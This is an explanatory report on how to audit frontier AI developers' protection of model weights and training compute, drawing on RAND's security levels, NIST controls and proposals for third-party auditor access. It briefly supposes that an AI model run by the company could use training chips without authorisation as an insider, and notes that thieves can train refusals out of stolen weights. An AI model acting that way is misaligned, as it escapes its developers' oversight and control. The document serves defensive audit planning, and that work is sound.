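# Prioritised security audits of access to AI model weights and training compute

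## Model weights, training compute and who might attack them

A prioritised security audit examines a company's safeguards in order of importance, starting with the routes most useful to an attacker, and records what the auditors did not examine. At a frontier developer (a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability), the audit covers two assets, model weights and training compute. Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without going through its developer. Training compute is the clusters of AI chips, with their storage and networks, that the company uses to train its models. An access path is a chain of accounts, machines, rooms or people through which someone could reach either asset. A large developer has more access paths than any team can check.

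### What a stolen copy is worth

A language model converts text into numbers, then multiplies and adds them in a very long series of steps. The weights are, roughly, the numbers it multiplies by. Training starts with near-random weights and adjusts them little by little, using a huge body of text, until the model's output is useful. The developer's spending on chips, data and engineering produces this one set of numbers. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, which a few commercial drives can hold.

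*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Those models are now old, and ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) puts the investment behind the most powerful models in the billions. A thief avoids these costs but still needs chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the layout of its layers), which RAND thinks an attacker might infer from the weights themselves. In 2024, RAND estimated that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). At that rate, GPT-4's training budget would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens.

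Stolen model weights lose value with time. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Stealing a frontier model could close that gap immediately, but the gap would start to reopen with the victim's next release.

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids most of its safeguards, because the request filters, misuse monitoring and account bans are all part of the developer's own service. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and that protection is in the weights themselves, but a thief can train it out again, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres. The developer cannot patch or switch off a stolen copy. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary of June 2026, describes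 "helpful-only" versions of models that companies keep for research and safety tests. These lack the usual built-in safeguards, so a thief would have little to remove.

### Theft, sabotage and unauthorised use

Theft of weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice it. Sabotage alters the training data, the code or the weights. Nevo, a co-author of the RAND report, treats theft, malicious modification and sabotage as separate dangers in his proposal *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, and Thiergart argues that sabotage grows more tempting as rivals draw level. A state with an equally good model gains little by copying a rival's but may gain a lot by slowing the rival down. Thiergart worries about covert sabotage whose effects are gradual at first, so that the developer spends money and months on a model that underperforms for no visible reason.

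Unauthorised use of training compute means that someone runs their own work on the company's chips, and they may never touch the company's models. The unauthorised user could be an employee, an intruder or, in Thiergart's account, an AI model that the company itself is running. She wants developers to treat such models as a new kind of insider.

To an auditor, theft should show up as a large outbound transfer, sabotage as a change that no one can explain, and unauthorised use as a job on the cluster with no legitimate owner. One powerful administrator account may allow all three. RAND's 2024 work covered only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights and excluded attacks such as the poisoning of training data. A company could therefore do well on RAND's scale and still have weak defences against sabotage, so an audit of training compute has to add its own checks.

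### Where the weights are

An auditor should expect to find model weights in several places. Finished models are kept in central storage, ideally encrypted. During training, the cluster also saves checkpoints, which are complete snapshots of the weights so far, so that a hardware failure does not lose weeks of work. A checkpoint from late in a run can be nearly as good as the finished model, and it is easier to overlook.

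A chip must hold weights in its memory to calculate with them, so every cluster that trains or runs a model has a working copy, normally unencrypted. This includes the machines that answer customers, which have to accept traffic from the internet. Securing the stored file does not stop an attacker who can read the chip's memory. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly favoured confidential computing, which protects data while a chip processes it, as the next step, but RAND did not consider it ready for production in mid-2024.

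RAND sorts the places where model weights are kept or used into five environments: training, research on trained models, internal use, public access through an API, and deployment on another organisation's premises. In 2025, Thiergart also mentioned researchers' own laptops, but expected companies to move away from keeping weights there. A single neglected copy can undo good protection everywhere else.

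The size of model weights helps defenders. Terabytes of data are slow to move and fairly conspicuous, and a company can gather them into a few guarded systems. Research ideas are much harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up on the techniques behind AI progress, found that such ideas can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

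### RAND's attackers and levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and drew up a list of 38 attack vectors, techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights. It grouped them in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising credentials, such as passwords
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing that system altogether, for instance through a misconfiguration
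- attacks specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers
- unusual access to data or networks, including wiretaps
- unauthorised physical access
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, from bribery to placing a candidate in a job

RAND searched for a real attack behind each vector on its list. Where public evidence was lacking, it relied on experts' testimony or their judgement that the technique was likely. In practice, an access path usually combines several vectors.

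RAND also divided attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defined a matching Security Level (SL) for each. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint both scales, and the table condenses them.

| Level | What it should withstand | The attacker, by RAND's measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
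| SL2 | Most opportunistic efforts by professional hackers | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or a member of staff with sensitive access |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with infrastructure built over decades |

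The attacker's budget is ten times larger at SL4 than at SL3, but the bigger change is that a state backs the operation, providing legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. RAND also estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. A company at SL3 therefore cannot assume it is too small to be the target of an OC4 operation.

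RAND defines its security levels cautiously. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its attackers, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly" be claimed to do so, and in 2024 it judged SL5 unattainable. Its experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against all attackers, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND presented the levels as guidelines and warned against treating them as a compliance regime.

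People still use the security levels as a yardstick. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) applies RAND's term to a data-centre standard aimed at the top level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a parallel scale for research ideas, and a company might reasonably hold its weights at level 4 and its ideas at level 2. Saying that a developer "is at SL3" is therefore unclear without specifying which of its assets are at that level.

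### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stood in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing security assessments and two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Reuters, whose account appeared in Daily Sabah, could not verify the report. The press coverage does not identify the assessors or the controls they checked.

Other evidence supports the rating, so it would be a mistake to dismiss it on that ground. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that neither was fully at SL3, according to Free Press Journal (2026). The same outlet cited Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, in which the company conceded that its defences were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state hackers using advanced techniques. Insiders are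 among the attackers SL3 should stop, so the concession fits "just below" better than "at". In June, *Closing the AI Security Gap* had put frontier companies at roughly SL3, and a year earlier Thiergart had estimated that most of them were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. These are informed judgements that may share sources, and none is a published audit.

Anthropic replied that defending against advanced state-backed attackers needed more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models was a matter of national security that required government and industry to work together. OpenAI said that model security was among its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Neither company disputed the level in the statements ProtoThema relayed.

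The December 2026 press coverage reports no confirmed theft of weights from either company. In April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, but the reports describe no copying of its weights. The Israeli site ynet, in *חשש בארה"ב*, noted that the Financial Times had offered no evidence of Chinese hackers stealing either company's models. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which a leading model of its time leaked permanently, citing a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

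This record may leave out thefts by states. Those leaks came to light because the files spread in public, whereas a state that copied weights for its own use would have strong reason to keep the theft secret. RAND notes that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years.

### What an audit is, and why its hours are scarce

An audit checks specific safeguards, called controls, against a stated standard and produces evidence and a written result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also calls for outsiders with deep access to non-public information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security.

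RAND's SL2 list includes a rule that weights be stored only on servers, never on local devices. A risk assessment estimates how likely a stray copy is and how much harm it would do. A penetration tester, acting as an attacker, tries to reach such a copy. Success proves that a path exists, but failure proves little about the paths the tester did not try. An auditor searches a sample of laptops and records how many held weights and how many machines were not searched. A certificate records that a body found the company compliant with a standard, within a set scope and on a certain date, and its value depends on the checking behind it. RAND's benchmarks list penetration testing, risk assessment and compliance with standards separately, and doing one does not mean a company has done the others.

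Few people can do this work well. Brundage and colleagues rank growing the pool of auditors without lowering quality among the most urgent problems in the field, and the higher RAND levels require testers who have dealt with intelligence agencies. Secrecy also slows auditors down. A list of a developer's weak points would itself be worth stealing, so some evidence may have to stay on site, where only part of the audit team can see it.

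The systems also keep changing, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Mathur reported on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. An auditor who spent one hour confirming each fix would need about nine working years to check them all.

Security work also takes time from research. Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen safety and security, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to such projects. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. An audit would account for a small part of such a delay, but it needs some of the same engineers to explain their systems and find the logs. Management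 has an incentive to keep the audit short because, as Nevo argues, a developer bears only a fraction of the harm if its models fall into the wrong hands, and it loses ground to competitors if it alone invests heavily in security. But RAND found that strength against one category of attack does not make up for weakness against another, and a week spent checking network rules would not show whether an employee has taken a bribe.

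## Choosing the standard, the auditor and the auditor's access

An auditor can record a finding only against a written requirement, so an audit begins with choosing a standard. RAND's security levels describe the attackers a company should withstand, but an auditor needs more detail, down to which setting to check on which machine.

### Standards written for AI

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) supplies this detail for one level. It sets out 262 controls adapted from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of safeguards maintained by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND thinks a company can introduce the controls step by step within six to twelve months.

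Many security auditors already know NIST's catalogue, because American federal agencies have to use it. NIST also publishes a procedure for assessing each control, in SP 800-53A, so auditors don't have to invent the checks. But RAND changed some of the material it borrowed from NIST to suit model weights, so an auditor should check that NIST's procedure still fits RAND's wording.

Passing all 262 controls shows little about a company's defences against a state. The controls concern weights, but many of them, such as limits on who can log in, will also protect the training cluster.

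Two other efforts are less useful for a first audit. The SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues is only a first revision, and a company that has not reached SL3 would probably fail much of it. It may be more useful for planning new data centres, which are expensive to change later. NIST (2026) is drafting "overlays", which adapt its catalogue of controls to particular kinds of AI system. Its January outline covers predictive AI and is meant for organisations that already have NIST's moderate set of controls in place, which an auditor cannot assume.

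### Certificates and legal duties

Frontier developers usually already hold general security certificates. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. The company decides which part of its business the certificate will cover, assesses the risks there, chooses its safeguards and justifies leaving out any of the 93 on the standard's reference list. A certification body then checks that the company does what it has written down. SOC 2 is an American type of report in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on controls that the company describes. A Type I report covers the design of those controls on a single date, while a Type II report also covers how they worked over a period, usually several months.

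Neither scheme has requirements specific to model weights or training clusters. An accurate certificate may cover only the service that customers use and leave out the research cluster where checkpoints are stored. An auditor who receives one should read the scope first and then, in a SOC 2 report, the exceptions, which list the checks that the accounting firm found had failed. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, accept that certificates strengthen confidence in particular technical claims, but see little evidence that outside assurance yet covers AI companies' controls as a whole.

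In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, though this is only one way to do so. Each signatory sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, which must include insiders and outsiders without state backing. The code's measures include a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, and an auditor can report any copy missing from it as a finding. But the company largely decides how far its goal extends to state attackers. The code also addresses risks from the model, so it does little to stop someone from using idle chips for unrelated work without permission.

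California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework that describes their practices, including how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. The law sets no minimum strength for that protection and requires no outside audit; legislators dropped an audit clause from an earlier version. An auditor can check whether a company keeps its promises, but a company that promises little will pass easily. The law's security provision does not cover use of the training cluster for other purposes.

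Companies also make voluntary commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a framework for catastrophic risks, and the company addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents. An auditor who read only the policy would miss some of the company's legal duties.

RAND has looked to the nuclear, chemical and health-care sectors for ways to make AI developers adopt security standards. For now, the company and its auditor largely choose the standard. It makes sense for most frontier developers to test against the SL3 controls and mark each one that also meets a duty under the EU code or SB 53. The auditor can then check the list of weight copies once and report the result under each requirement it applies to.

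Training compute needs additional checks, which the company and auditor will have to write themselves. At a minimum, every job on the cluster should have a named owner and an approved purpose, and every change to training code or data should be traceable to the person who made it and the person who reviewed it.

### Examining, interviewing and testing

The wording of a control can determine the result of an audit. One RAND list of controls for AI systems includes "encrypt model weights and restrict access to authorized personnel only". A company that had authorised its entire staff would meet the access requirement, so the auditor has to ask who is authorised and why.

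NIST's catalogue has a similar weakness, because it leaves many values for the organisation to fill in. FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance*, from the US programme that approves cloud services for federal use, reproduces one such control, AC-02(03). This control requires an organisation to disable accounts within a set time once they have expired, no longer belong to anyone, violate its policy or have gone unused for a set period. FedRAMP sets the values in some other controls but leaves these times to the organisation. A company that allowed itself 90 days to disable accounts could comply while a departed engineer kept a working login for three months, so the auditor's first finding may be that the time limit is too long.

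SP 800-53A gives the auditor three methods of gathering evidence. Examining means reading documents, settings and records, or watching an activity. Interviewing means questioning the people who run the control. Testing means operating the control under set conditions and comparing the actual result with the expected one. For each requirement, the auditor records "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". NIST also lets auditors vary how deeply they look and how many items they cover, so two auditors can both report that they examined a control after doing very different amounts of work.

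Suppose a company, the example developer, has 4,000 staff accounts and a policy of disabling each one within 24 hours of its owner leaving. Over the past year, 500 people have left, 120 of them contractors.

The auditor starts by examining the policy, the settings of the program that disables accounts every night and the records of ten departures. Everything matches, and if she stopped there she would write "satisfied".

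She then interviews the administrator who runs the program. He explains that the personnel system reports employees' departures automatically, but managers report contractors' departures by email, sometimes late. This gives her a reason for doubt, though she has not yet seen an account that stayed open.

For the test, the company creates a dummy account with access to the training cluster and marks its owner as departed. A day later the account can no longer open email, but its key still works on the cluster, which keeps a separate list of users. The result is now "other than satisfied", and the problem affects employees as well as contractors. The test has now shown the auditor which list to examine, so she goes back to the records and compares the cluster's list with all 500 departures, which avoids sampling error. She finds that eleven former staff still have working keys.

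Testing can also miss problems, because it shows only how a control behaved on one day, perhaps on a system that staff had tidied up for the visit. If the administrators switch the nightly program off during long training runs, a test done between those runs will pass. An interview is more likely to reveal the habit.

No team can apply all three methods to every control. Suppose each control takes two hours to examine, one hour to cover in interviews and eight hours to test. Using all three methods on 262 controls would take 2,882 hours, nearly a year and a half of one person's work. Examining all 262 but limiting interviews and tests to the 40 most important would take 884 hours. A report should therefore state which methods were used for each result, because a "satisfied" based on reading a policy is much weaker evidence than one based on a test.

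### In-house, co-sourced and external auditors

A company can audit itself, hire an outside firm or combine the two. In the combined arrangement, known as co-sourcing, an internal chief audit executive directs outside specialists.

An internal audit team is separate from the security team and reports to the board, so the people who built the controls do not assess them. Gomez and colleagues note that internal auditors can, in principle, see everything in the company, so they can check more deeply and continuously than most outsiders. The EU code is another reason to have such a team, since its eighth commitment requires signatories to make someone responsible for assuring the board that their risk management is adequate.

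Gomez and colleagues argue that in-house and co-sourced teams expose fewer secrets to outsiders than a fully outsourced audit, but raise more doubts about independence. They consider co-sourcing more flexible because the chief audit executive can give different people different degrees of access. They also class the protection of weights as a "system-level" subject, for which ordinary IT and security auditors already have many of the skills. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities requires scarce AI specialists, so a weight audit may be easier to staff, at least at the lower security levels.

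Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how far a reader can rely on an audit's result. AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, in which auditors depend heavily on information from the company and mostly reach conclusions about a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public material, take less on trust and assess the company as a whole. At AAL-4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 infeasible for now.

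These assurance levels are independent of RAND's security levels, which describe how strong the protection is. An assurance level describes how certain the auditor is of that strength. A company could have SL3 defences that an auditor has confirmed only at AAL-1, largely on the company's word. A report that claims a security level should therefore give an assurance level too.

For a first audit of weights and compute, co-sourcing looks like the best compromise, provided that the outside auditors control the conclusion. Internal staff can examine the most sensitive rooms and logs. The outside auditors should pick the controls and records to test, because a company that picks them can steer the result without saying anything false. Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors to set their own criteria, and would let the company correct factual errors before publication but not influence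 the verdict.

### The White House accord

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported in September that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives reports from both. The accord does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to set standards themselves.

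According to a Reuters report of 4 December, carried by The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. They committed to having minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have the board committee review compliance by the same day. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the minimum standards exist.

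A larger problem for anyone worried about theft is that these audits may not cover it. The companies agreed to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", and the controls described in press accounts concern what a model can do and whether it enters systems it shouldn't. The accounts do not mention people stealing weights. A signatory could probably meet every deadline without anyone checking who can copy its models. If a company wants the same auditor to check security as well, the contract should name weights, training compute and the standard to use.

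Anthropic's policy provides for two kinds of outside review, and neither is a security audit. In the first, outsiders read and publicly comment on the company's Risk Reports, which cover security among other subjects. Anthropic wants these reviewers to have expertise in evaluating dangerous capabilities and propensities, which is of limited use for checking a cluster's user list. The review is required only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the company's oversight bodies, requests it, or if a report both covers models capable enough to automate AI research and has redactions that stop readers from judging its conclusions. In the second, a third party checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. This review explicitly excludes the quality of the results.

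### Embedded evaluators and the dispute over Accenture

OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic's evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys models. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as the first evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic is also giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

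Accenture was already Anthropic's business partner. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with the firm and training on its Claude models for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Anthropic will also pay Accenture directly for the evaluation. In response, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter, described by Tom's Guide, that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. A harsh report could endanger a partnership worth far more to Accenture than its evaluation fee.

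However, companies have always paid their financial auditors, and a firm of Accenture's size can supply people in a field that is short of them. It also has many other clients, so it could survive losing Anthropic, whereas a small evaluator that relies on contracts from AI companies might not. Anthropic's rules for choosing the reviewers of its Risk Reports exclude organisations with a financial interest in Anthropic and warn against teams that depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue. Those rules do not cover embedded evaluators. If they did, Accenture's eligibility would depend on whether a joint business counts as a financial interest.

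Payment is only one way a company can influence its auditor. METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, but Anthropic could still review and edit the published summary. METR approved the final text. Tom's Guide notes that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public.

The objectors have the better case when an audit is meant to reassure people outside the company. Readers cannot tell whether a commercial partner softened its report, so even an honest favourable verdict from Accenture would carry less weight. Its staff could still do useful work for Anthropic's board. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial relationships and impose cooling-off periods on people who move between AI companies and auditors. They also propose standard contract terms, to stop companies shopping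 around for a lenient auditor, and a body to supervise auditors.

### The auditor as an access path

Every outside auditor gives attackers another possible way into the company. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) maps these risks for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with contributions from 39 experts. It distinguishes three levels of access. At AL1, an outsider can only put questions to a model and read its answers. AL2 adds partial access to the model's internals, and AL3 gives full access, including to the weights.

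Their access-risk matrix then rates how much each type of access contributes to each type of harm. A high rating means the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder to cause without it. A medium rating means the access helps appreciably, and a low rating means it contributes little or indirectly. The table gives the ratings most relevant to a security audit.

| What the outsider can reach | Theft of the model | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts the job |
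|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Model internals, read only | High | High | Medium | Not rated |
| Model internals, with power to change them | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Evaluation data and results | Not rated | High | Medium | Not rated |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, and they had model evaluators in mind, whose needs differ from a security auditor's. To find out who can copy a file, an auditor needs the list of permissions and the log of past copying, but doesn't need to open the file. A security audit can therefore avoid read access to weights, which has a high rating for theft risk in the matrix.

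Access to infrastructure is harder to avoid, because the auditor has come to check the network layout and server settings. Hurel and colleagues describe this kind of access as the hardest to detect and revoke. The simplest precaution is to give the auditor no account. Instead, a company engineer types the commands that the auditor chooses on a company machine while the auditor watches. This takes up the engineer's time. A dishonest engineer could also show a doctored view, so the auditor should ask for important facts from two systems that different people run. The engineer should keep research work off the screen, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that a glimpse can be enough to give away an idea.

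Some tests do require a login. The RUSI paper's recommended precautions include physical security keys, the narrowest permissions that allow the work, recorded sessions and credentials that expire automatically. The paper also recommends that the developer assess the evaluator's security before granting access. Hurel and colleagues recount that in August 2025 attackers stole access tokens belonging to a chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce customer databases, and used the tokens to extract large volumes of data. The group that reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 also got in through a contractor's access.

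### What stays on site and what the company can redact

Gomez and colleagues sort the information auditors need into four kinds, which suggest a rule for what may leave the company's premises. Structural information, such as policies and organisation charts, can usually go to the auditor's office. Procedural information, such as the design of a control, can go there too once the company has removed machine names and network addresses. Auditors should hear or read operational information, which includes interviews and incident records, on site and take away notes without names. Technical information, such as logs, code and live settings, should stay on the company's machines, and the auditor should take away counts, for example that 11 of 500 former staff still had working keys.

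The full list of audit findings should be protected as carefully as the logs. The RUSI matrix rates evaluation results high for accidental exposure, and audit findings are more useful to an intruder than most evaluation results. The full list should stay on site, where the board and the people fixing the problems can read it.

A published version of the audit report can leave out the names of staff and suppliers, the location of equipment and details of unfixed weaknesses. It should keep the standard, the areas covered, the methods, how many items were checked and how many failed, and the areas the auditor did not check. Without this information, a reader cannot tell whether an audit that found no problems was thorough or checked very little.

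Anthropic's policy on Risk Reports is a reasonable model for handling redactions. The company discloses that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason for it. When there is an external review, the reviewers see a nearly complete text and comment publicly on whether the redactions were justified. SB 53 lets companies redact their published frameworks to protect trade secrets and security, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years.

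### Whether outside access is worth the exposure

Supporters of outside access worry that a company has an interest in a good result. Brundage and colleagues argue that third parties are right to distrust firms that check their own work, given the record of self-checking in other industries. They also point out that companies routinely show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers under controlled terms. Hurel and colleagues add that commercial pressure can give well-meaning developers blind spots, and cite a 2025 British government paper that found evaluators struggle to get the information they need.

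The case against giving outsiders access is that each one brings devices, habits and an employer that the developer does not control. Hurel and colleagues found some risk in every type of access, since even a minor foothold can help an attacker prepare a larger operation. Six auditors would add only 0.15 per cent to the example developer's 4,000 accounts, but they would be particularly attractive targets because they would learn the weaknesses of the whole company, while most employees know only one part of it.

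The sceptics' best example is Meta's LLaMA model. Meta gave it to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the full weights soon appeared on a file-sharing network. But those researchers had the model itself, which a security auditor never needs. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that not all their examples come from third-party evaluations and that some of the threats remain hypothetical. The benefits are no better measured, since nobody knows how many thefts outside audits have prevented. Both sides also have a stake in the outcome. Google, which has models to protect, supported the RUSI project, and several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies or promote auditing.

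Whether an audit does more good than harm probably depends more on the form of access than on whether the auditor is an outsider. A small, vetted team that works on site without accounts or copies adds little exposure, and it can find faults that staff have stopped noticing, like the keys on the example developer's cluster. Giving remote logins to a large firm whose security is weaker than the developer's could well do more harm than good. The developer can check the auditor's systems against the relevant SL3 controls before the work begins. If the systems fall short, the auditor should work only on the developer's machines.

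## Listing the ways in and ranking them

An auditor who has a standard and permission to look around still has to decide what to check first, so she needs an inventory of the access paths and a way to rank them. The company's network diagram is a poor place to start the inventory because it shows the connections engineers planned and can miss forgotten ones that a thief could use.

### Working backwards from the weights

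The auditor first lists every copy of the weights and every cluster that can train a model, including rented ones. The company should be able to supply a first draft, since signatories to the EU code are already expected to have a register of unreleased weights. ASIS, an association of security professionals, notes that the code also covers weights in transport and in temporary storage, so the list should include servers that briefly hold a copy during a transfer.

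She then looks for copies of the weights that are missing from the draft. Storage bills show which teams pay to keep terabytes of data, and the cluster's job records show which programs loaded a model and from which folder. Searching for very large files is quick but unreliable, because engineers usually split a model's weights across many smaller files and also make compressed versions that store each number in fewer bits.

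The auditor starts from each copy of the weights and works outwards, listing the machines that can read it, the accounts that can log in to those machines or send them commands, and the people who can create such accounts. The auditor also lists the rooms that contain the machines, and the suppliers and employees who can enter those rooms or change the software. A chain of access is complete when it reaches something an outsider could get at, such as a public web page, a delivery or an employee with debts.

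Suppose a researcher at the example developer put a checkpoint on a test server for an experiment eight months ago and forgot about it. The program that builds the company's software every night can log in to that server. It also downloads a free software package maintained by a volunteer. Anyone who took over the volunteer's account could reach the checkpoint in three steps, but a list of "people with access to weights" would not include the volunteer.

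This method saves time because it skips weaknesses that don't lead to the weights. It cannot find a path to a copy that nobody knows about, so the auditor should also approach the inventory from the attacker's side. She can check which entries fall under each of RAND's nine categories of attack. If there are none in the human intelligence category, the team has probably overlooked bribery.

After a team has traced a few dozen paths, the same items keep turning up. Suppose the example developer's team has traced 40 paths, of which 28 leave through the same outbound gateway and 17 pass through the accounts that administer weight storage. The team marks the gateway and these accounts as choke points, because a failure at either would open every path through it, so checking it covers many paths at once. The team then groups the paths into areas that it can audit as units, since an inventory with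 a separate line for each of the company's 4,000 accounts and 2,000 access grants would be too long to use.

Developers can eliminate some ways in before ranking the rest. RAND advises them to cut both the number of systems that hold weights and the number of people with access. Deleting a forgotten checkpoint takes a minute and is less work than auditing the server that stores it.

### Entries that companies often miss

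RAND lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data as a separate attack vector, and old checkpoints fall into this category. It estimates that a criminal gang or insider has a 40 to 60 per cent chance of exploiting such a copy, and that a standard state operation has a more than 80 per cent chance. The auditor should ask for the rule on deleting checkpoints and then look for any older than it allows.

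Engineers try out changes in test environments, which are copies of the working system. These often have looser rules, since a mistake there is supposed to do no harm. But some faults appear only with a full-sized model, so an engineer may load real weights for a short test and leave them there afterwards.

Contractors may be recorded only in their own employer's personnel system, so the developer's staff list will omit them. Outside evaluators are even harder to find, because a research or policy team may have arranged their access for a single project. That access may use a special route with the usual filters switched off, and the IT department may not know about it. The auditor can ask the finance department for a list of everyone the company pays and the legal department for a list of everyone who has signed a confidentiality agreement, then compare both lists with the user accounts.

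Some accounts don't belong to a person. Programs use them to log in to other programs, AI agents hold credentials for the systems they work on, and most companies keep an emergency account in case the normal login system fails. Resignations and job changes usually prompt a company to remove access, but they don't apply to these accounts.

### Multiplying likelihood by impact

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) treats risk as a function of how likely an event is and how much harm it would do. Under the guide, an assessor estimates likelihood in three steps. She judges how likely someone is to attempt the attack within a stated period, given the attackers' intentions, abilities and choice of targets. She then judges how likely an attempt is to do harm, and combines the two estimates. In the example from the FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30*, the first estimate is how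 likely attackers are to try to overwhelm a website, and the second is how likely such an attempt is to take it offline.

The example developer's software build pipeline is the chain of programs that turns source code into running software. If there is a 20 per cent chance that someone attacks it this year to steal the weights, and a 20 per cent chance that the attempt succeeds, the chance of theft this year is 4 per cent. The chance of theft can never be higher than the chance of an attempt, but this is easy to forget when the ratings are words. A team that combines a "low" chance of an attempt with a "very high" chance of success and writes down "moderate" has rated theft as more likely than an attempt.

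Impact helps rank the paths when one leads to the newest weights and another to a two-year-old checkpoint, or when the team is comparing theft with sabotage. When every path leads to theft of the same model, the ranking depends mostly on likelihood, and no company has a record of weight thefts from which to estimate it.

The method's main advantage is that it makes people write down their guesses. NIST asks for a rationale for each value, so that different experts can reach the same result from the same data. If an assessor writes "20 per cent, because two of our suppliers had intrusions last year", a colleague can challenge the estimate. NIST also warns that an assessment is valid only for a limited time, so each estimate needs a date.

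### Risk matrices and their critics

Many teams avoid numbers and use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side, severity on the other and a priority in each cell. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) raises four objections. First, typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, less than 10 per cent), because very different risks end up in the same cell. Second, a matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Third, its categories are no basis for dividing a budget. Fourth, people must interpret the categories themselves, so two users can rate the same risk in opposite ways.

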